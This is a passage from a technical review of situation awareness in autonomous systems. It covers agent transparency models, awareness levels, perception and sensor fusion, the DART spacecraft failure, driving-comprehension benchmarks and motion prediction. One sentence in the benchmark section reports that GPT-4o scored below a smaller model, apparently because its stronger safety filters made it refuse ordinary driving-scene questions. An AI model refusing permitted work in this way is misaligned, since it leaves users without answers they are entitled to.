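Operators of robots and other automated agents often couldn't tell what the agent was doing or why. To address this, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the SAT model of what the agent's display should show. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent took into account. Level 3 covers its predictions, including likely consequences, the chance of success and uncertainty.

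In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) imagine soldiers patrolling with a small unmanned vehicle. A soldier's display begins to flash with a proposed change of path, because mortar fire has recently hit the path ahead and a rock ledge shelters another. The proposed change belongs to SAT Level 1, and the mortar fire and the ledge belong to Level 2. An estimate of the squad's chance of getting through would belong to Level 3.

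Chen and colleagues borrowed Endsley's idea of working out what an operator needs to know. They also drew on a method of programming agents around beliefs, desires and intentions, and on advice that operators should see an automated system's purpose, process and performance. As a result, the levels changed meaning. Their Level 1 includes the agent's proposed action, even though that action concerns the future, and the agent's reasons for its plan have no obvious place among Endsley's levels. They also dropped the idea that the levels build on one another. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, and can skip the reasoning.

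Boyce and colleagues tested the model on 45 college students, who watched a simulated vehicle and answered questions about what it was doing. One group saw only its current status, a second also saw its reasoning, and a third saw its projections and their uncertainty as well. The researchers expected the answers to improve with each addition, but found no significant difference between the groups in either answers or workload. With about fifteen people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

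Trust rose over the session only in the group that saw status and reasoning, and only on one of the surveys. The result is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues had warned that more transparency need not mean more trust, because an operator who can see that an agent is unreliable ought to trust it less. Boyce and colleagues nevertheless predicted that trust would rise.

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports more positive results. Across several studies, operators consistently performed their tasks better as agents became more transparent. Both findings can be right, since situation awareness and performance are different things, but the model's effect on performance is better supported than its effect on situation awareness.

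### Grading a whole system

Another line of work began with very small machines. In *A framework of awareness for artificial subjects*, Jantsch and Tammemäe (2014) use the example of a battery-powered skin patch that monitors temperature, heart activity and other signals. The patch has to assess whether its wearer is healthy, ill, improving or getting worse. It also has to assess itself, checking whether it is still attached, its sensors work and it has enough energy left. Because its power is so limited, its designers need to know which features of awareness justify the energy they use.

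The framework's basic unit is awareness of a single property, such as the wearer's temperature. Tukarić, Samardžić and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Situational Awareness Assessment of a Novel ATC Support System*, restate its seven conditions, which would apply to the patch roughly as follows:

1. Meaning: the patch takes measurements and derives the property from them by a sensible interpretation, so that 39.2°C becomes "fever".
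2. Robustness: the interpretation is reliable. If the patch has half peeled off and reads 27°C, the result shouldn't be "hypothermia".
3. Attribution: the patch places the value on a scale of desirability, where fever is bad and a normal temperature is good.
4. Appropriateness: the patch reacts suitably to what it has perceived, for instance by alerting a nurse.
5. History: it keeps a record of how the property has changed, and in particular of whether deviations are growing or shrinking.
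6. Goals: it can assess how well it is meeting all its goals, which might include making the battery last until morning.
7. Goal history: it can assess how well it has met those goals over time, and whether its performance is improving or deteriorating.

Jantsch and Tammemäe combine these conditions with further requirements to define six levels of awareness.

| Awareness level | Conditions | Further requirements |
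|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 | The output is a fixed function of the input, so the same input always gets the same reaction |
| 1 | 1–4 | The system adapts, by working to reduce the gap between a measured value and a reference value |
| 2 | 1–4 and 6 | It is aware of at least one property of itself and one of its environment, regularly forms a single assessment of itself as a whole, and bases its actions on observations, expectations and goals concerning both |
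| 3 | 1–7 | As for Level 2 |
| 4 | 1–7 | It can also simulate the effects of its actions on the environment and itself, and search for a better action if the result is anomalous |
| 5 | 1–7 | It also distinguishes itself and its environment from a group of peers that have their own goals |

Jantsch and Tammemäe use the word "level" differently from Endsley. Endsley's levels describe how well one situation is grasped at one moment. A controller, for example, may have projected the course of two aircraft but only noticed a third. Jantsch and Tammemäe's levels grade the design of a whole system, and the grade stays the same whatever the system is registering at the time, so a Level 5 car could still miss a pedestrian.

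A simple conflict alert ranks very differently on the two scales. It uses the positions and speeds of the two airliners to calculate how close they will come, and sounds an alarm if the distance is under five miles. This is projection, which is part of Endsley's highest level. But the alert's output is a fixed function of its input, so on the other scale it belongs at Level 0, the lowest. That scale requires prediction only at Level 4, where the system must predict the effects of its own actions. Much of the progression from Level 0 to Level 5 consists of self-assessment, memory and the recognition of peers, none of which is one of Endsley's levels.

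The two schemes also differ on action. Under the appropriateness condition, a machine that predicted a conflict and did nothing would lack awareness of it, whereas a controller who did the same could still have good SA on Endsley's account. The condition makes sense for a designer, who has no use for a patch that detects fever and does nothing. But it also recreates the problem that critics found in accident reports, because a bad reaction now counts by definition as evidence of missing awareness.

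The bottom of the scale is easy to reach, and the firefighter's gas analyser would probably qualify for Level 0 if its readings are robust. At the other end, Tukarić and colleagues rated AISA, a prototype support system for air traffic control, conditionally at Level 5. A single number can also hide differences between systems, since one may have a longer memory but cruder sensors than another. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) prefer to describe awareness as a profile with several dimensions. That seems better suited to comparing a drone with a skin patch, though less convenient for a buyer or regulator who wants a pass mark.

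### Systems that model themselves

Research on self-aware cyber-physical systems extended this interest in self-assessment to machines ranging from implanted insulin pumps to Mars rovers. These systems are meant to assess both their own state and their surroundings, and to use both in making decisions while they run. A rover, for example, has to weigh the scientific value of a rock against the charge left in its battery. The list of what a controller needs to know left out fatigue, but the equivalent for a rover is among the most important things to track. Researchers in this field count verification among their main unsolved problems.

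In June 2021 the European Innovation Council, an EU funding body, opened a call for research proposals named "Awareness Inside". The call text, reproduced in DevelopmentAid's *Awareness Inside* (2021), attributed slow progress to the difficulty of agreeing what it means to be aware. *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024) reports that the eight funded projects still differed in their views of awareness. One project, ASTOUND, was building a chatbot and used "awareness" and "artificial consciousness" mostly interchangeably. Another, EMERGE, studied how a shared awareness might arise among very simple robots with no common language.

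SymAware, a project on groups of autonomous vehicles and drones, is the closest to Endsley's model. CORDIS's *Symbolic logic framework for situational awareness in mixed autonomy*, an official EU report on the project, describes human SA using the three levels and argues that robots have to make decisions that go beyond human-based models.

*Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Tanevska, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes each block of the architecture. A perception block turns data from cameras and laser scanners into a structured description of the surroundings. A knowledge base holds lasting information such as traffic rules, much as a mental model does for a person, and a communication block exchanges information with other vehicles. The situation awareness block draws on these, and a planning and control block uses its contents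 to move the vehicle. This changes the vehicle's physical state, which the perception block then measures.

Inside the SA block, four elements replace Endsley's three levels. Casablanca, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SymAware*, write an agent's SA at a given moment as

σ = (*b*, *ι*, *v*, *r*),

where *b* is what the agent takes the current state to be, *ι* is intent, *v* is the amount of uncertainty and *r* is risk. A function that the designer has to supply computes the next σ from the current SA of all the agents, the agent's own control input and the paths that all of them have followed so far.

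Risk has an exact definition. The designer writes the task as a specification φ in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". For a delivery drone, φ might be

□ *clear of other drones* ∧ ◇ *landed*,

meaning that the drone always keeps clear of the others and eventually lands. The risk is the probability that the drone's actual course will violate φ, and the controller must keep it below a limit ε. If ε is 1 percent and a planned route has a 2 percent chance of violating φ, the controller has to find another route.

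The state element corresponds well enough to perception. Risk combines projection with the part of comprehension that relates a situation to a goal, in a form that software can calculate. However, it includes only the dangers covered by φ. If φ has no clause about people on the ground, a route over a crowded playground adds nothing to the drone's calculated risk. Uncertainty has its own element, which Wardziński would presumably have supported.

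There is less agreement about intent. Della Santina and colleagues describe it as working out what other agents want, either from their messages or by watching them. In the software Casablanca and colleagues describe, the controller stores the agent's own intent, which other agents can learn through communication. Two cooperating drones can exchange intentions this way, but a vehicle has to work out the intent of a child beside the road by watching, because the child sends no messages.

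The project has started to build a model of human drivers from data. Tanevska and colleagues showed 206 licensed drivers a series of pictures with a narrated story, in which a self-driving car either encountered a vehicle cutting in on a motorway or slowed down near a hidden school. At each step the participants chose what to do, from checking their phone to taking over the wheel. The researchers turned the answers into Markov chains, models that give the probability of each next state from the current one alone. The probabilities differed significantly with the scenario, the drivers' demographics and how much information the car displayed. In a moving car, people may take over earlier or later than they did in front of a screen.

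SymAware's software provides a structure for modelling awareness but leaves designers to supply most of the content. Its perception component can act as a limited sensor or as an "omniscient oracle" that reads the true state of the simulated world. The oracle lets developers study coordination between vehicles without first solving perception, but it provides little evidence of how the vehicles would perform with real cameras. Casablanca and colleagues tested the framework on three simulated case studies.

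### Ten requirements for artificial SA

Some engineers still use the three levels almost unchanged. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), on the design of human-shaped robots, proposes a separate check for each level. It proposes judging perception by how many objects the robot detects and how many of its detections are correct, comprehension by whether the robot's interpretations are right, and projection by how accurate its forecasts are and how far ahead they remain accurate.

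Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, thinks a machine that advises people in dangerous work needs much more. He considers large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as assistants to air traffic controllers. He sets ten requirements for "artificial SA", a term he says does not refer to conscious awareness.

The first three requirements come from Endsley: the system must continuously take in live data, combine it into a coherent picture using knowledge of the field, and model what will happen next. Two more arise because a computer has to hold the knowledge. The system needs access to its operational history, from the last few seconds to the last few weeks, and a complete record of how it got from data to output.

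Hildebrandt derives the other five from work on distributed SA, agent transparency and levels of automation. Operators must be able to inspect the system's internal state. The system must estimate each operator's workload, attention and trust. It must follow explicit rules about when to inform, recommend or act. If it consists of several agents, it must detect and resolve contradictions between their assessments. It must also monitor its own reliability, including whether a situation is beyond its competence.

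Hildebrandt's example is an aircraft that leaves its course to avoid bad weather. One software agent has already put this aircraft's path and another's on a watchlist because they converge. A second looks up the five-mile separation rule and finds that controllers resolved similar cases by telling one aircraft to descend. If one agent forecasts a conflict in four minutes and another expects the conflict to resolve itself, a supervising agent makes them re-evaluate before the controller sees anything. With four or five minutes left and the controller moderately busy, the rules require an urgent recommendation. The system never sends commands to operational systems, because the controller is legally responsible for separation. The design implements Endsley's distinction between awareness and decision in software, although Hildebrandt counts that software among the requirements for artificial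 SA.

He then rates three designs. A language model on its own meets none of the ten requirements and gets only "minimal" for comprehension and projection. A model that retrieves documents before answering partly meets four. A group of agents that share a knowledge graph (a database of facts and the relations between them) gets "supported" on all ten.

These ratings are judgements about what each design could do in principle. Hildebrandt did not test the three designs on the same traffic, and building a prototype was still the next step. The verdict also follows largely from how he defines the designs, since a model with no connection to live data cannot perceive live traffic. The document-retrieving design is rated lower on projection than the bare model it contains, which looks like a mistake.

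The rating for self-monitoring is the most doubtful. Hildebrandt marks self-monitoring as supported in the multi-agent design, but he also calls it the hardest requirement and isn't sure that current technology can meet it. Checking whether a system's confidence is justified requires ground truth, which is available in a simulator but mostly not in live traffic. His design relies partly on agents checking one another, and he concedes that agents built on the same language model are likely to make the same mistakes.

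## Perception and comprehension in an autonomous system

Hildebrandt's software agents start with aircraft that radar systems have already detected and located. A driverless car or mobile robot has to detect and locate objects itself, from camera pixels and laser echoes, before it can work out what they mean.

In a machine, perception consists of estimates of which elements exist, what kind of thing each one is and what state it is in. The machine is itself an element, so these estimates include its position, speed and remaining fuel. Comprehension consists of the relations among the elements and their significance for the task. For example, a car's estimate that a cyclist is 14 metres ahead and moving at four metres per second is part of perception. Its conclusion that she is in the car's lane, and that the lane is too narrow for overtaking her, is part of comprehension.

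### Where perception ends

Researchers disagree on whether labeling an object "pedestrian" belongs to perception or comprehension. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, a review of driving technology, put the detection and tracking of objects at Level 1, perception. Bavle, Sanchez-Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *From SLAM to Situational Awareness*, a survey of mobile robotics, put object detection under comprehension, along with the robot's estimate of its own position. They treat perception as mainly the sensors and the processing that makes sensor readings usable. *Humanoid Factors* likewise places all semantic understanding after sensing. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments*, split semantics between the two levels. They class objects and sensor readings as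 "low-level semantics" at Level 1, and the understanding built on them as "high-level semantics" at Level 2.

Changing the goal helps to separate perception from comprehension. If the passenger in an autonomous car picks a new destination, a person crossing the road is still a pedestrian but may no longer be in the way. Labelling her a pedestrian is therefore perception, while judging that she is in the way is comprehension. This also fits Endsley's account of air traffic controllers, who take in an aircraft's call sign at Level 1, the perception level.

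*DriveHierarchy* (2026), a set of driving questions for AI models, puts hazard recognition in its lowest rank, "perceptual grounding", next to counting objects. That seems wrong, because whether something is a hazard depends on what the system is doing. For example, a wet floor is a hazard to a walking robot but not to a flying drone.

"Parked" is harder to classify. It probably counts best as comprehension, though the choice matters little. A car is parked whatever anyone's goal is, which suggests perception, but a camera shows only that the car is stationary. The software has to infer that it is parked from the kerb, the empty driver's seat and the absence of a red light ahead, and those are relations among elements.

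Even the category "pedestrian" depends partly on goals. Engineers gave it to the detector because the car must not hit people, whereas a street-sweeping robot might need "litter" instead. If the engineers forget people in wheelchairs, the resulting miss will look like a perception error, although it began with their judgement about what matters. The boundary between perception and comprehension is therefore partly a convention. A missed pedestrian is a perception error for Ullrich and colleagues and a comprehension error for Bavle and colleagues, so nobody can compare error counts by level without checking where each study puts the boundary.

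### From sensor readings to objects

Different kinds of sensor have different weaknesses. As Bavle and colleagues describe, camera images blur during fast motion and are poor in low light. Lidar, which measures distances by laser, has trouble with reflective and transparent surfaces. Radar can detect glass, but its echoes may bounce off several surfaces and produce "ghost targets" where no object exists. Wheel sensors miscount when a wheel slips. Most designers therefore prefer to use several kinds of sensor.

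The first step is detection, in which a neural network takes one camera image or one lidar sweep and draws a labelled box around each object, or labels every pixel. The result covers a single instant and does not link a pedestrian in one image to the same pedestrian in the previous image.

To associate new detections with known objects, the software predicts roughly where each object should appear next and matches the detections to those predictions. If it swaps two people who pass each other on the pavement, both will seem to have turned round. The software deletes objects that go unmatched for long enough, so a car can lose its record of a pedestrian who is behind a parked van.

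Filtering then combines the prediction with the measurement. Suppose the software predicts that a pedestrian is 20 metres away, with a typical error of two metres, and the lidar measures 23 metres, with a typical error of one. A Kalman filter, the classic method, weights the two by their variances, which are the squares of those errors. The share of the disagreement that it accepts, called the gain, is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is

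20 + 0.8 × (23 − 20) = 22.4 metres.

The typical error of this estimate is about 0.9 metres, smaller than that of either source. But the quality of the calculation depends on the error values that engineers specify. With a gain of 0.1, the estimate would be 20.3 metres, and the software would stay close to its own prediction even as successive measurements differed from it.

Sensor fusion applies similar arithmetic to readings from several sensors, or uses the sensors for different tasks. In one method that Bavle and colleagues describe, a network finds an object in the camera image, and the software then examines only the lidar points in that direction to locate the object in three dimensions. The sensors' clocks must be synchronised. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a late reading puts objects in the wrong place.

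A robot can also represent its surroundings without identifying objects. An occupancy map divides the surroundings into cells and assigns each cell a probability of being occupied. Designers can initially mark every cell as unknown or as unoccupied. A robot that treats unseen cells as unoccupied may plan a path through space that no sensor has checked.

### Whether anything is there

A Kalman filter estimates an object's position on the assumption that the object exists, so existence has to be assessed separately. A radar ghost can have a very precise estimated position even though no object is there. A child mostly hidden behind a car certainly exists, but the software's estimate of her position may be uncertain by a metre or more.

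Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a pedestrian is standing on a given patch of road. The detector responds to 95 percent of real pedestrians, and it also gives a false alarm on 2 percent of empty patches. After one detection, Bayes' rule gives the probability that somebody is there:

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.32.

If 100 of 10,000 patches contain a pedestrian, the detector finds 95 of them. It also raises false alarms on 2 percent of the other 9,900, or 198 patches. Only 95 of its 293 detections, about 32 percent, are real, which is lower than most people expect from such a good detector.

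A second, independent detection will confirm about 90 of the 95 real pedestrians but only four of the 198 false ones, which raises the probability that a confirmed pedestrian is real to 96 percent. This improvement depends almost entirely on the two detections being independent. If half of the false alarms have a lasting cause, such as a reflection on a wet road, they will recur at the second look. Then 99 false alarms remain alongside the 90 real pedestrians, and the probability is only 48 percent. If everything that triggers the detector once always triggers it again, the second look adds no information and the probability stays at 32 percent.

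Successive images from one camera are far from independent. A life-size poster of a person can look like a real person in every frame, while a lidar would measure a flat surface. A reading from a different kind of sensor is therefore often more informative than another image from the same camera.

The starting probability matters just as much. Outside a school at closing time it might be 20 percent instead of 1, and a single detection would then raise it to 92 percent. Here understanding the situation improves perception, and Ullrich and colleagues describe methods that use such understanding to direct a car's perception. The probability is also worth passing on to the rest of the software. If the detector outputs only a yes or a no, with a no for anything below 50 percent, the planner receives a no even when there is a one-in-three chance of a person in the road.

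### A spacecraft with the wrong position

The most instructive failure of machine perception may be that of DART, a NASA spacecraft that miscalculated its own position and velocity. Launched in April 2005, DART was meant to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes how it instead hit the satellite less than 11 hours into a 24-hour mission. DART was closing in at 1.5 metres per second on impact, but its navigation software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second.

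The software continually estimated DART's position and speed and compared them with sensor measurements. When the two differed too much, it discarded its estimates and restarted from the main GPS receiver, whose velocity readings were off by about 0.6 metres per second. The team knew about this bug but had never installed the fix. The estimates would still have recovered with the original gain, but late in development the team had lowered it without proper testing, which gave the software's own estimates too much weight. As a result, the estimates drifted off again after each restart, and the cycle repeated about every three minutes throughout the mission. Pre-flight tests did not reveal the velocity problem because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly.

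DART also carried a laser-based sensor that could have measured the distance directly, but at first it supplied only the satellite's direction. To switch the sensor to full operation, DART had to fly through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. It missed the sphere by less than two metres. From then on, its estimate of the direction became increasingly accurate while its estimate of the distance stayed wrong. This combination lined DART up with the satellite, so better perception of the direction made the collision more likely.

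The collision-avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same navigation data as the guidance system, so it did not provide an independent check. Its rule for what to do near a satellite may have been sound, but the rule could not help because the system's distance estimate was wrong.

DART's software was wrong about the fuel as well. Almost four minutes after the collision, it started the retirement manoeuvre because it calculated that the tank was nearly empty, although about 30 percent of the fuel remained. Operators on the ground had noticed the navigation trouble hours earlier but could not intervene because DART's designers had given it no means of receiving commands.

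### How engineers build comprehension

The most direct approach is to write the meaning down in an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things that exist and the relations they can have. Ruan and colleagues describe one for roads, which divides the world into mobile entities, static entities and parameters for how these relate in space and time. Engineers can attach rules to it, for instance that a car must give way if a pedestrian is on a crossing ahead. People can read and check such rules. However, Ruan and colleagues point out that ontologies describe simplified situations and may fail in complex or unexpected ones. For example, the rule about pedestrians doesn't cover a lorry that has broken down on the crossing.

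A knowledge graph adds facts about particular things to the general categories, as in the AISA project's graph of aircraft and airspace. A scene graph similarly describes what the sensors have found, with objects as nodes and relations such as "on" or "next to" as links. Three-dimensional versions can cover a whole building, recording the class, material and shape of each object and the room it is in. Early ones needed a finished 3D model of the building and so could represent only stationary objects. Later ones added moving people, and a system called Hydra builds the graph as the robot moves.

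Bavle and colleagues want to go further. In their view robotics has split into compartments, with some researchers working on mapping, others on object recognition and others on forecasting. They also complain that some systems work out the robot's path first and build the scene graph afterwards, so that knowing about rooms does nothing to correct the path. They propose the situational graph, or S-Graph, which holds all of this in one structure with three layers:

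1. The tracking layer stores keyframes, which are snapshots of the robot's estimated position together with its sensor readings at that point.
2. The metric-semantic layer is a map of surfaces such as walls, each linked to the keyframes from which the robot observed it.
3. The topological layer records which walls form a room or corridor and how these areas connect.

Later versions, *S-Graphs+* (2022) and *S-Graphs 2.0* (2025), have four layers: keyframes, walls, rooms and floors.

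The software adjusts all the layers of the graph together to find the arrangement that best fits every measurement and relation. Suppose a robot's estimate of its heading drifts as it goes down a corridor, so that the mapped walls begin to bend. Because the graph records that the two walls belong to one corridor, the software can straighten the walls and the robot's path at the same time. *Situational Graphs for Robot Navigation in Structured Indoor Environments* (2022) reports that the higher layers improved the robot's estimate of its own state in tests on simulated and real data, including data from construction sites. *S-Graphs+* was on average 10.67 percent more accurate than the second-best method.

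This is good evidence that relations help a robot locate itself, but weaker evidence of comprehension, because the improvement was in estimating position, which belongs to perception. An S-Graph can record that a room has four walls, but not that its only door is the way out in a fire. Other software has to work out the significance of the relations. Bavle and colleagues describe their implementation as early and present the full S-Graph, which would include outside knowledge and forecasts, as a target.

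Risk scores come closer to significance. Ruan and colleagues built several for robots that search damaged buildings. The robot's camera picks out hazard signs, and the software calculates

risk = Σ *Hᵢ* / *dᵢ*²,

where *Hᵢ* is the danger level of sign *i* and *dᵢ* is its distance, so halving the distance to a sign quadruples its contribution. An explosives sign gets the highest danger level. A poison sign gets the lowest, because poison doesn't harm a robot. A human rescuer in the same room would need a different table, which is just what one would expect if comprehension depends on whose task it is.

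Another score measures signs of human activity. Keys or a phone count for more than a backpack, because people usually keep them on their bodies, and objects count for more when they are close together. To measure closeness, the formula divides by the difference between the objects' distances from the robot. As printed, it is undefined for a single phone, where that difference is zero. It would also count two phones on opposite sides of the robot as close together if they were equally far from it.

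Ruan and colleagues set the weights by hand, partly because they knew of no dataset that covered all the factors and partly so that operators could understand and adjust the weights. The scores changed with the surroundings in a mock disaster site, but this sensitivity does not show that the weights are right.

Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, remove the need to write rules or weights by hand. They have learned from enormous amounts of material, presumably including some about broken-down lorries. However, nobody can look up the rule behind an answer. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which presents a driving model of this kind, partly allows for this in its test. An answer counts as fully correct only if the model identifies both the key object and the right decision, so a lucky guess about braking is not enough.

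### Free space that a car should not use

Ullrich and colleagues judge that comprehension in automated driving is still limited and that human drivers remain better at weighing all the relevant information. They illustrate this with two traffic scenes in which perception finds a similar stretch of free space ahead of the car. One is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane, where they consider the free lane unconditionally drivable. ("Unconditionally" is a bit strong, since somebody in the queue may pull out.)

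The other scene is a street just after lessons have ended, with a school on the right and a school bus waiting on the left. Children may come out between the parked cars, so even the legal speed limit may be too fast. The map of free space is correct, but it doesn't connect the school, the bus, the time of day and the gaps between parked cars. Ullrich and colleagues add that the meaning of the scene depends on whether it is a weekday or a holiday.

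A programmer could give the car a calendar in an afternoon, but somebody first has to realise that the date matters, and then think of the football match, the street market and countless other circumstances that change how the car should interpret a stretch of road. Ullrich and colleagues consider the main challenge to be handling all these unusual cases sensibly and in real time. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, because their paper is a qualitative literature review.

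Robotaxis have also had trouble with school buses on real roads. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo robotaxis in November 2026. The cars had passed stopped school buses with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo had finished installing a software fix a year earlier, but "a majority" of the incidents the regulator identified happened after the fix, according to its filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

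The cause is still unknown, and the regulator's query is meant to establish it. A car might fail to detect the stop arm, or it might detect the arm but not treat it as an order to stop, which would be a failure of comprehension. It might also get both right and then plan badly, and each of these failures would need a different fix.

### Testing comprehension directly

One way to test comprehension separately from perception is to give a model a correct description of the scene. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with multiple-choice questions about traffic rules in five countries. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The study tested 14 models on images from a driving simulator, then on written descriptions in place of the images. GPT-5 pro scored best overall.

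| Difficulty | What the question involves | Correct with images | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single rule | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| 2 | Compatible rules about fixed things, such as signs | 83.7% | 87.0% |
| 3 | Compatible rules about other road users | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| 4 | Compatible rules of both kinds | 69.8% | 75.8% |
| 5 | One rule requires what another forbids | 44.2% | 47.4% |

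Thirty human drivers answered a sample of 100 questions from each level and got more than 98 percent right. At the fifth level, replacing the images with text raised GPT-5 pro's score by only about three percentage points, so poor visual perception explains very little of the gap between it and the humans. The text may even make the task easier, since whoever describes a scene has already chosen which details matter.

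The fifth level tests whether a model knows which of two rules takes priority. This ability depends partly on training. Ma and colleagues raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-VL 8B, from 35.0 to 60.2 percent at this level by training it on their material, asking it to reason step by step and letting it look up relevant text. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

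The right rule also varies by country. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) gave models questions whose answers depend almost entirely on a regional traffic rule. The strongest models without special training scored 58 to 63 percent when given the correct rule, and 40 to 46 percent when given an irrelevant one from the same country's handbook. A specially trained model fell only from 67 to 63 percent. *GeoDrive-Bench* attributes this to the model having absorbed the regional rules, so that it could discount a misleading one. That may be right, but a model that paid less attention to the supplied text would produce much the same pattern.

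*GuardianBench* (2026) comes closest to testing comprehension by changing the goal. It contains 1,512 pairs with the same scene but different instructions, only one of which creates a hazard. For example, a household robot might be told to dust a shelf or to water the plant on it, with a plugged-in radio underneath. A model that merely recognises dangerous-looking objects should give the same answer to both instructions. In 85.1 percent of the hazardous cases, the reference explanation combines at least two pieces of common-sense knowledge.

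Other tests are less informative. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), the best model scored 57 percent, close to the human baseline of 62.5 percent, but people may have missed more than a third of the questions because of how the questions were written or presented. They did better with animations than with collages of still images. The smaller GPT-4o-Mini also beat GPT-4o by 13 points, which the study connects with stronger safety filters in larger models. A refusal to answer doesn't show whether a model understood the scene. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), which used a smaller set of 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, found that three open models could recognise the broad type of hazard but could not reason reliably about its details.

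All these tests grade answers. As *Vision and Language* (2026) points out, a correct description of a scene doesn't guarantee safer braking or yielding. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) graded behaviour instead. They tested planners, the software that chooses a car's path, in simulated streets with 34 kinds of traffic sign. The simulator reported each sign directly to planners that could use it, so those planners couldn't misread it. They also arranged the scenes so that obeying a sign took a decision, for example by making the forbidden road the shortest way to the destination.

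Standard planners both obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9 to 9.0 percent of cases. They had no explicit access to the traffic rules, so this mostly shows what happens when a planner is not given the meaning of a sign. An ordinary measure such as arrival rate can easily hide the problem, because the planner that scored 2.9 percent reached its destination 73.7 percent of the time.

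Smirnova and colleagues then trained one planner on examples of rule-abiding driving, and its score rose from 5.9 to 72.3 percent. To test whether it was using the signs, they replayed 580 scenes with each sign left in place but its identity removed, and the score fell from 72.8 to 15.4 percent. Obedience was unaffected only for the pedestrian crossing sign, where the road markings and the people gave the same information.

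By the functional standard, this planner comprehends single signs fairly well, since a sign's meaning governs what it does on the way to its goal. In most of its remaining failures, it obeyed the sign but never reached the goal, which happened in 24.7 percent of all test runs. It broke the rule in only 3.4 percent. The test did not systematically combine several rules, the condition in which the language models did worst.

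*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested whether four general-purpose models could steer a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt. The result is better evidence about control than about comprehension, because the car could keep moving while the model was still computing its next command.

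## Projection: predicting what happens next

A car cannot stop or swerve instantly, so it has to act on where people will be in the next few seconds as well as where they are now. Predicting where they will be is part of projection, the third level of SA. Bavle and colleagues define projection for robots as forecasting the future states of the robot and the agents around it.

Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb. Extrapolating her current motion puts her in the same place three seconds from now, since she isn't moving. This is a crude form of projection because it makes no use of comprehension. If the car has registered that a bus is pulling up across the road, it can allow for the possibility that she will run to catch it.

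Risk assessment uses a forecast to work out what harm could follow. *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier, 2014) describes a common method in which software looks for collisions between predicted paths and estimates how likely they are or how soon they would happen. Planning decides what the car itself will do. If a car correctly forecasts that a pedestrian will step out but drives on anyway, the failure is in its planning.

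### Methods and their assumptions

The simplest method assumes constant velocity. A road user at position *p* with velocity *v* will be at *p* + *vt* after *t* seconds if they don't turn, brake or speed up. Lefèvre and colleagues consider such physics-based models useful for less than a second ahead. A Kalman filter can also estimate the prediction's uncertainty by repeating its prediction step without new measurements, which produces a bell curve that widens with time. But the curve has only one peak, so if a pedestrian is equally likely to stay at the kerb or cross, the peak falls halfway between the two outcomes, where the pedestrian probably won't be.

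Intention-based models first estimate which manoeuvre a road user intends, using cues such as a turn signal or the direction of a pedestrian's gaze, and then generate a path that fits it. If the estimate is right, these forecasts stay accurate for longer. They also depend on how the software classifies the road user, and this dependence contributed to the fatal Uber crash of 2018. Many such models assume that road users move independently, which is false at a junction. In 2014 Lefèvre and colleagues judged the models that did account for interaction too slow for real-time use.

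Current predictors are mostly neural networks trained on recorded traffic. They typically take in a map and about a second of everyone's movements, and give six possible paths for a road user, each with a probability. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle, as the full-sized networks tested in *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) needed 21 to 60 milliseconds per forecast. The main assumption is that new traffic will resemble the recordings. Forecasting each road user separately can also produce futures that cannot all happen. *SHARP* (2026) reports 5,533 potential collisions among the predicted road users when separate forecasts were simply combined, and 973 after a further module adjusted them jointly.

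An occupancy forecast estimates the probability that each cell of an occupancy map will be occupied at each future moment, without identifying the occupant. This suits crowds, in which individuals are hard to track. It assumes that the planner does not need identities, and omitting them loses some information. If two neighbouring cells each have a 10 percent probability, the forecast could refer to one person who might be in either cell or to two different people.

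A reachable set contains every place a road user could get to within stated limits, without assigning probabilities. *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules* (Koschi, Pek and colleagues) assumes by default that a pedestrian accelerates at up to 0.6 m/s² in any direction and moves at up to 2 m/s. The software raises these limits if it measures higher values. It then narrows the set using traffic rules, which keep pedestrians off the road outside crossings, and drops a rule once a pedestrian breaks it or can no longer avoid doing so. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) also includes road users who may be hidden from the sensors.

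### A pedestrian 30 metres ahead

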